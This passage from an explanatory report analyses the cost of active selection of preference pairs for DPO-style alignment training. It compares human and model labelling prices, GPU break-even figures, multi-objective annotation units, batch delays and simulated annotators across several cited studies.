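The estimate assumes that human annotation would require the same numbers of pairs as the judge's did, with one judgement per pair. It also assumes that all responses cost the same, which is reasonable because random choice draws evenly from the 30 models. It scales down the loop's cost in proportion to the number of prompts. Counting all 32 hours towards the 10,000 pairs would raise the break-even price to about 0.55 cents.

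The $3 an hour is an assumption, not a quoted rate for the experiment's GH200 chips. *Balancing the Budget* reports a rental price of about $1.75 an hour in early 2025 for the L40S, a less powerful GPU. The break-even price per label would be 0.23 cents at that rate and 1.3 cents at $10 an hour. With labels at $1.30 each, selection would save money until a GPU-hour cost about $1,000.

Including the cost of training could reverse the result for the cheap judge, because random choice requires training on 50,000 more pairs. Selection would break even if training took 6.4 GPU-hours per 10,000 pairs. In *Balancing the Budget*, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 maths examples took about an hour on one L40S. DPO takes longer per example because it processes two responses and also needs the reference model's probabilities.

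### How large a saving has to be

The number of random pairs that one selected pair replaces, $S$, matters far more with model labels than with human ones. The next table holds the computing costs of ActiveUltraFeedback fixed and varies only $S$.

| Random pairs per selected pair | Break-even price of a label at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 29 cents |
| 1.5 | 5.7 cents |
| 2 | 2.8 cents |
| 3 | 1.3 cents |
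| 6 | 0.4 cents |
| 10 | 0.1 cents |

At $1.30 per label, selection covers its computing costs even if random choice needs only 2.3% more pairs. At one cent per label, it covers them only if random choice needs about 3.5 times as many. A developer who pays people to label can therefore use selection despite considerable doubt about the sixfold figure, but one who uses a judge needs to be more certain of it.

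Selection is also more attractive when the judge needs more compute. When Melikidze and colleagues let their judge reason before scoring, it ran about 15 times slower. Under the same assumptions, random choice with this judge would take 640 GPU-hours and selection about 205. But the slower judge gave worse labels, matching 73.5% of UltraFeedback's recorded preferences instead of 76.7%, so there was no reason to use it.

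A smaller candidate pool reduces the compute needed for generation. With only the five largest and five smallest models, 10,000 selected pairs would take 84 GPU-hours if compute scales with the number of parameters, about the same as for random choice. The estimate falls to about 45 GPU-hours if every response takes the same compute, but this is unrealistic because the five largest models contain 72% of the parameters in the pool. Some of the large models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the true figure is probably below 84 GPU-hours. The sixfold saving may also not hold for this pool, where selection gained less from the full set of prompts.

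APL's 20.2-fold overhead adds 172 seconds per batch of 64 labels, or about 0.2 cents per label at the same GPU price. The larger problem is that its selected pairs did no better than random ones.

### Pairs, scores and comparisons

The cost ranking of the ActiveUltraFeedback rules depends on whether we count pairs, judge calls or human comparisons. Scoring a response takes four judge calls, so one random pair takes eight. The human column gives the fewest pairwise comparisons that would do the same job if people never made mistakes.

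| Rule | Responses scored per pair | Judge calls | Human comparisons | Cost at $1.30 per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Random | 2 | 8 | 1 | $1.30 |
| DRTS | 2 | 8 | 1 | $1.30 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 16 | 3 | $3.90 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 120 | 43 | $55.90 |

MaxMin and DRTS are about equally efficient per pair under DPO, but each MaxMin pair requires 15 times as many scored responses, or 43 times as many human comparisons. DeltaQwen needs the least annotation under DPO by any of these measures, but it performs worse than random choice under IPO and SimPO.

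### Several objectives per pair

Choosing a unit for counting annotations is harder when a developer wants separate labels for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) count one label for one pair under one objective as a unit. They give each method 300 units per round for six rounds, or 1,800 in total.

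The OGC-DPO method chooses both which response pair to label and which objective to label it for. For each objective, a small add-on to a frozen model estimates which response the annotator would prefer. Suppose the model in training gives response A a 60% chance of winning, while the estimates are 90% for helpfulness and 55% for harmlessness. The model differs from the estimates by 30 points on helpfulness and 5 on harmlessness. OGC-DPO multiplies this difference by a measure of how new the pair's gradient is for that objective, similar to the score in ActiveDPO. If the gradient is equally new for both objectives, the helpfulness label scores six times as high, and the developer can skip the harmlessness label.

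ActiveDPO and APO select whole pairs and collect labels for every objective. With five objectives, a budget of 1,800 units covers only 360 pairs, while random selection and OGC-DPO can spread the same budget over up to 1,800 pairs. This accounting is fair if every label costs the same. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that counting pairs would be better if one annotation returned all the labels for a pair.

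Human annotation often falls between the two cases, because reading the responses takes most of the time. Suppose reading a pair costs $1.00 and each question about it costs another $0.06. Collecting 1,800 labels then costs $468 if annotators answer five questions on each of 360 pairs, and $1,908, about four times as much, if they answer one question on each of 1,800 pairs.

OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but this doesn't show which method is cheapest for human annotation. On the five-objective dataset, Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.55 with OGC-DPO, 69.46 with random selection and 69.41 with ActiveDPO. With differences this small, giving ActiveDPO five times as many pairs could easily change the order.

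### Learning curves in dollars

Banerjee and colleagues plotted win rates against the money spent on data for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each trained with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. $100 buys 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 synthetic ones. Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, after which win rates levelled off. One model's helpfulness win rate fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000.

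Human data from HelpSteer3 had little effect at those budgets. At $13,000, enough for 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never did so on summaries.

One of the learning curves for human labels falls before it rises. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of summary comparisons before training and about 20% after training on 230 pairs, so a trial with a few hundred labels would have made this dataset look harmful. The model needed about 6,000 pairs, or $7,800, to return to 41%, and reached 53% with 12,000.

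The comparison doesn't isolate the value of a human label, because the synthetic pairs also had different prompts and responses. A model also judged the results. On 50 helpfulness comparisons, its judgements matched those of two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time.

Mixtures that split $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than the better source alone, even with 95% to 99% of the money spent on human data. But the human pairs in these mixtures were not chosen for their difficulty, and *RLTHF* (2025) reports much better results from targeted human labels. GPT-4o labelled the data first, and human labels then replaced or confirmed its choices on the 6–7% of pairs that the method selected. A reward model trained on the resulting labels relabelled the whole dataset for DPO. The final model beat one trained entirely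 on human labels.

At $1.30 per human label and one cent per model label, having a model label every pair and people label 6% of them costs about 9 cents per pair, roughly a fifteenth of the cost of using human labels throughout. The reward model may have contributed much of the improvement by removing inconsistent labels, so the result doesn't show that the other 94% of human labels were worthless.

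### Costs that the curves leave out

An adaptive method has to wait for the labels on one batch before choosing the next. ActiveUltraFeedback uses batches of 64, so 10,000 pairs take about 156 rounds. With a judge that returns labels in seconds, the delay hardly matters. Lambert describes human data arriving from vendors in weekly batches, and at that pace 156 rounds would take three years.

Collecting a random dataset can be much faster. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of training its chat models, reports more than a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. That averages over 70,000 a week, enough to label all the UltraFeedback prompts in one batch. Larger batches would make active selection faster, but the selection rule would then choose more pairs using outdated estimates. Melikidze and colleagues didn't vary the batch size, so its effect on the saving is unknown.

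Tuning an active rule could use more labels than the rule saves. Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 ensemble settings for each active rule, on 10,000 pairs each. Doing the same with human annotators would need up to 120,000 labels per rule, twice as many as the random dataset contains. To avoid this, a developer would have to take the settings from a simulation, and they might not suit human annotators.

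The whole ActiveUltraFeedback project, including failed runs, used about 200,000 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is $600,000, or roughly nine times the saving on one dataset at $1.30 per label. The code and data are public, so other developers don't have to repeat this work, but a new rule or domain may require some of it again.

Reusing the labels can also reduce the saving. Active selection reduced the number of pairs needed to train a reward model only from 60,000 to about 40,000. A developer who wants one dataset for both DPO and a reward model should budget for that smaller saving, worth about $26,000 at $1.30 per label. Labels collected online also concern the mistakes of one model at one stage of training, so they may be less useful for the next model, which may make different mistakes.

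The cost of a label can also depend on the selection rule. As Llama 2 improved, annotators rated a sharply rising share of pairs as nearly equal. A rule that favours close pairs would select more of these, and annotators would take longer to judge them and disagree more often. If each selected pair needs three annotators and each random pair needs one, a sixfold saving in pairs becomes a twofold saving in judgements. DRTS should have the opposite effect, since it mostly pairs a good answer with a bad one.

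Choosing the annotator can matter as much as choosing the pair. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, describe a model in which annotator $j$ prefers response A with probability

$$p = \sigma(\beta_j\,\Delta r)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is A's lead in reward and $\beta_j$ is the annotator's reliability. One label carries $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$ of information about the lead. For a tie, a label from an annotator with a reliability of 2 is four times as informative as one from an annotator with a reliability of 1, so it is worth up to four times the price. For a lead of 1, the ratio falls to about 2. For a lead of 3, the more reliable annotator's label is less informative because they almost always choose A. Expert labels are therefore best used on close pairs, provided the developer can tell in advance which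 pairs are close and which annotators are reliable.

### Simulated and human labels

The main experiments on active selection didn't pay people to label new pairs. Models provided the labels behind both ActiveUltraFeedback's sixfold saving and Google DeepMind's tenfold one. Lin and colleagues explain that they used a reward model to avoid paying for annotation in every round, since existing datasets contain no human labels for responses a model has just written.

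A simulated annotator can be much more or much less consistent than a person. Vu and colleagues use the same Bradley-Terry formula throughout to convert reward-model scores into noisy labels, but the scale of the scores varies widely between datasets. On their safety dataset, scores often differ by 5 or more, and the higher-scoring response then wins at least 99.3% of the time. On the other two datasets, most scores lie between 0 and 1, so a response that leads by 0.1 wins only 52.5% of the time. OGC-DPO's advantage was largest on the safety dataset and very small on the others. The near-random labels may explain this difference better than the number of objectives.

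Replacing a judge with people would also change many labels. On data from AlpacaEval, the scoring method behind ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time. People often disagree with one another too, so the judge wasn't necessarily wrong in the other cases. Neither the sixfold nor the tenfold saving comes with a test of whether it would hold with human labels.

Some studies do use human labels, but they address slightly different questions. *RLTHF* took its human labels from existing datasets, as Han and colleagues did for their larger DPO experiment. This tests selection on real disagreement, but only among pairs that someone had already chosen to label. Meta's annotators compared new responses from successive versions of Llama 2, which shows that online collection of human labels is possible at scale. However, *Llama 2* doesn't compare a selection rule with random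 choice.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* comes closer to measuring annotation cost. People labelled 5,000 comments for the study. Its active-learning condition used 530 of those labels, worth $44, compared with $316 for the full training set of 3,800. The task was hate-speech detection, so each label covered one short comment and was used to train a classifier. The study does not show whether a similar reduction is possible when people compare two long answers and DPO trains a language model on their choices.
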